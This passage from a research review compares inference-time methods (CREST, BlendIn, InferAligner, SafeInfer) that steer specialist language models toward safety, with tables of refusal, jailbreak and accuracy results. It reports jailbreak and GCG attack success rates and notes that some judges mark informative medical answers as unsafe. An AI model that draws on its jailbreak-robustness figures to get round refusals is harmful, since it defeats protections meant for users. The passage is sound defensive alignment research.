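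The paper is also inconsistent about what the score measures. It describes the score in one place as accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and in another as the word overlap between the model's free-form answers to patients' questions and a doctor's replies. Separate measures of similarity to the doctors' replies fell slightly, including one computed by a sentence-comparison model, which went from 0.596 to 0.581. Similar wording is a weak check on medical advice because a wrong dose changes very few words. The financial model had no skill test.

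### When the guide does not let the answer end

Gan and colleagues found a much larger loss of skill when the guide could intervene throughout an answer. They used their earlier method, BlendIn, which mixes in the guide's predictions wherever the target is uncertain. The target was Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from Mistral. An answer counts as "buried" if the correct number appears in the text but a later number replaces it as the final answer.

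| Guide | Answers that ran past a stop token | Correct answer buried | GSM8K, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

A model ends its answer by generating a special stop token. Where the specialist would stop, a general chat model may assign a high probability to adding an explanation or a follow-up, and this can outweigh the specialist's probability of stopping. In one example, the specialist reached the correct answer of \$18, but the text continued and the scoring program took a later number as the answer.

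Buried answers account for nearly all of the accuracy loss that Qwen3-8B caused. Accuracy fell by 51.3 percentage points, while the share of buried answers rose by 49.8 points. The reasoning was therefore mostly sound, and a reader would often have found the right answer followed by unwanted text. This is less serious than wrong arithmetic, but it would still break any software that reads the last number.

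Answers ran past the stop token just as often with Llama and Gemma guides, but accuracy fell by only about three points. Running past the token was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, and what the guide adds afterwards must matter as well. Gan and colleagues' results support their conclusion that nobody can predict which guide from another family will be harmless. Results from the other fields are just as uneven. With the Llama guide, 64.6% of a coding model's answers and 28.4% of a medical model's ran past a stop token, while with Ministral none did in either field.

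Gan and colleagues also argue that no method working on token probabilities can avoid the problem. This is less convincing, because BlendIn normally leaves the target alone when its top token has a probability of at least 0.4, so it should not override a stop token that the target predicts confidently. The paper counts outputs that contain a stop token before their actual end, which suggests that the program sometimes kept generating after one. An obvious fix is to end the answer whenever the target's top token is a stop token. Gan and colleagues considered several other remedies, such as using guides from the same family or reading the first number instead of the last, but did not test this one.

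### Steering hidden states through a fitted map

The proposed alternative, CREST, changes the target model's hidden states, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next, instead of adjusting token probabilities directly. Hidden states differ in size and meaning between model families, so CREST must first fit a translation between the two models.

The setup uses 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. The program finds the guide's layer where the two groups differ most and picks the target's layer at about the same relative depth. It then runs all 100 prompts through both models and fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the target's hidden states from the guide's:

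$$W = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert H_{\text{target}} - H_{\text{guide}} W^{\top} \rVert_F$$

Each row of $H_{\text{target}}$ and $H_{\text{guide}}$ is the corresponding model's hidden state for one prompt, and the double bars denote the square root of the total squared error. The program also builds a detector by comparing the target's hidden states when it has begun a safe answer with those when it has begun an unsafe one.

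For each request, the method then works as follows:

1. The target writes a short opening by itself, 15 tokens long for code and mathematics and one token for medicine.
2. The detector gives this opening a threat score $s$ between 0 and 1. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the target continues without help.
3. Otherwise, the guide processes the request with a safety instruction in front of it, and separately processes the target's opening. The difference between its two hidden states, scaled to length one, is the safety direction $d$.
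4. For the next 50 tokens, the program adds the translated direction to the target's hidden state $h$. After that, the target continues alone.

The addition and its strength are

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\rho\,W d, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\max}}{1 + e^{-10(s-\tau)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the average length of the target's hidden states at that layer. A request exactly at the threshold gets half the maximum strength, and one that scores 0.1 above it gets 73%.

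The fitted map is the weakest part of the design. A hidden state in models of this size contains thousands of numbers, so many different matrices $W$ would fit 100 examples equally well. Adding a random direction of the same size would show whether the translation matters, but the paper does not try this, although it tests many of its settings.

### What CREST achieved

Gan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide for all three specialists. For the two methods they compared with CREST, they chose guides from each target model's own family to limit the problems with stop tokens.

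| Specialist | Safety measure | Alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mathstral-7B | Safe responses on XSTest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals of unsafe medical questions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These changes are small. The coding result is a difference of about 14 answers out of 351, and CREST's lead over Nudging in mathematics is about five prompts out of 450. The team also tuned the settings for each field, and other choices did worse. With a Qwen guide, for example, the insecure-code rate was 0.16, and with a Gemma guide the mathematics score was 0.91, slightly below the unguided model's.

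The coding test checks for insecure patterns in code written for legitimate requests, rather than for refusal, so a model can improve its score by writing less working code. For example, when the detector had a low fixed threshold, the insecure-code rate fell to 0.10, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell to 0.05. With the standard settings, problem-solving in all three fields stayed within 0.01 of its level without steering.

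That is good evidence that the detector does not interfere with ordinary questions, at least in mathematics, where Mathstral solved about 80% of the problems. The coding evidence is weaker because the coding model solved only 23% even without steering, which is surprisingly low for a specialised model.

MedGemma already refused 99% of the unsafe questions, so it had almost no room to improve. Its maximum steering strength was also 60 times lower than the other two models', so it is unsurprising that CREST changed so little. Refusal is a questionable goal for some of the questions in this test. For example, one user asks whether muscle twitches could be a sign of a neurological problem, and the judge marked a calm, informative answer from the guided model as unsafe.

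The score depended heavily on the first few words of each answer. When Gan and colleagues removed them before judging, CREST's medical score fell from 0.99 to 0.96, a drop nearly as large as the differences between the methods. The removal also made 24 answers appear less safe than the unguided model's. In 17 of these, the model had refused in an opening clause, such as "As a medical assistant, I can't", that the judge never received.

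CREST was the fastest of the three methods, taking 1.3 times as long as the coding model alone, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. It is faster because it calls the guide model at most twice per request. But it requires access to both models' hidden states, as well as a set of safe and unsafe prompts from the relevant field. Gan and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

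### Borrowing a direction from a close relative

Wang and colleagues had already tried steering specialist models this way in 2024. Their method, InferAligner, takes a steering direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat and adds it to the hidden states of specialists built from Llama-2-7B. It needs no map between the two models' hidden states, which are the same size and, because the models share an origin, seem to represent much the same things.

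The direction is a refusal direction of the kind Kissane and colleagues measured, taken from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. As a gate, the program computes a similar direction in the specialist itself and checks how far each request lies along it. The program adds the chat model's direction only if the request looks harmful, and does so in the middle layers at every token.

| Specialist | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Accuracy in its field |
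|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 38.4% → 0.0% | 48.2% → 0.2% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Medicine | 31.6% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 0.0% | 42.7% → 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 36.8% → 0.0% | 42.2% → 0.0% | 39.0% → 39.0% |

These are the strongest safety results for any specialist here, but the test was easy. The harmful prompts used to build and test the gate all came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones were trivia questions and exam problems. The gate therefore had to separate requests such as bomb-making instructions from ordinary arithmetic problems, and the evaluation did not include harmless requests that look harmful.

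The gate probably accounts for much of the safety improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator without a suitable chat model could return a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens, and they report that this has a similar effect. The chat model's main benefit is then that it explains its refusals. The gate's success also means that the specialists' internal states still differed between blunt harmful requests and harmless ones, even though the specialists often complied with the harmful ones. Gan and colleagues say that specialist training damages this internal signal, yet their detector relies on it.

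The specialists lacked a usable way to turn recognition into refusal. When Wang and colleagues added a specialist's own direction instead of the chat model's, it did not reduce harmful answers effectively. Chhabra and colleagues found something similar when they wrote a refusal direction permanently into the weights of their medical model. The medical model's own direction lowered the success rate of the GCG attack from 31% to 25%, while the original chat model's direction, inserted at the same layer, lowered it to 4%. Both results favour using a direction from a related aligned model over amplifying the specialist's own.

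Anyone who controls the training has the simpler option of adding safe answers to the training data. When Wang and colleagues added 100 to the specialist models' data, harmful answers to plain requests fell to 0.7% or less in every field. The added answers were less effective against jailbreaks, which still succeeded about 14% of the time in finance and mathematics. Accuracy was unchanged in finance and fell by about two and a half points in medicine and mathematics.

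*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines hidden-state steering with a change to token probabilities. It adds a vector derived from examples of safe answers to the hidden states, then lowers the probability of tokens that either the steered model or a deliberately harmful copy favours. Harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 20.0% to 2.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 65.0% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 17.8% to 20.1% for the Llama model, and GSM8K scores fell by less than half a point for both models.

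SafeInfer was not tested on any specialist models, though it is sometimes grouped with methods for them. The closest was a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat with individual facts edited, which is a much smaller change than medical or financial training. SafeInfer reduced that model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 13.1% to zero. The method also requires training a harmful model, which many organisations would prefer not to keep.

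### Why the two mathematics results differ

One mathematics model lost 0.4 points on GSM8K when guided by AlignBeam, and another lost 51.3 when guided by BlendIn. The simplest explanation is that the two methods act at different points in the answer. AlignBeam stops guiding after at most 20 tokens, long before most solutions end, so the specialist model normally ends its answer without guidance. BlendIn can intervene at any uncertain point, including the end. CREST, which also preserved accuracy, stops guiding about 65 tokens into an answer.

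If this is right, guidance from a general model does not necessarily disrupt a specialist model, and the damage comes from guiding the parts of an answer that depend on specialist training. But guiding only the early part of an answer leaves the later part unchecked, which is where disguised requests and abandoned refusals lead to harm.

This explanation is unproven, however, because the two experiments also differed in almost every other way. AlignBeam guided DeepSeek-Math with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was given a permissive prompt, while BlendIn guided Mathstral with Qwen3-8B. A test that kept BlendIn's models but limited its guidance to the first 20 tokens of each answer would largely settle the question and would be easy to run.

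### Nine models in four fields

The specialist models in these experiments differ in at least three ways that could affect the outcome. One is their starting safety, which ranges from DeepSeek-Math, which refused 12.6% of HarmBench-Standard requests, to MedGemma, which refused 99% of the unsafe questions in its own test. A guide can make DeepSeek-Math much safer, but it can only leave MedGemma's safety unchanged or reduce it. AlignBeam reduced the wealth-management model's safety in this way on disguised requests.

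Chat training matters too. DeepSeek-Math, the only chat-trained model of the three in AlignBeam's main experiments, needed the longest guided opening. Methods also differ in how the guide is related to the target. InferAligner used a chat model with the same parent as the target, while AlignBeam used a single Qwen guide for every specialist. CREST's gains varied with the guide's model family.

Separating these influences would take many more models. The main experiments with AlignBeam, CREST and InferAligner cover nine specialist models in total, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and no specialist appears in more than one of the three papers. Medicine, finance and mathematics each have at most three models. There is only one coding model, and it was tested for insecure code, not for whether it refuses to write malware.
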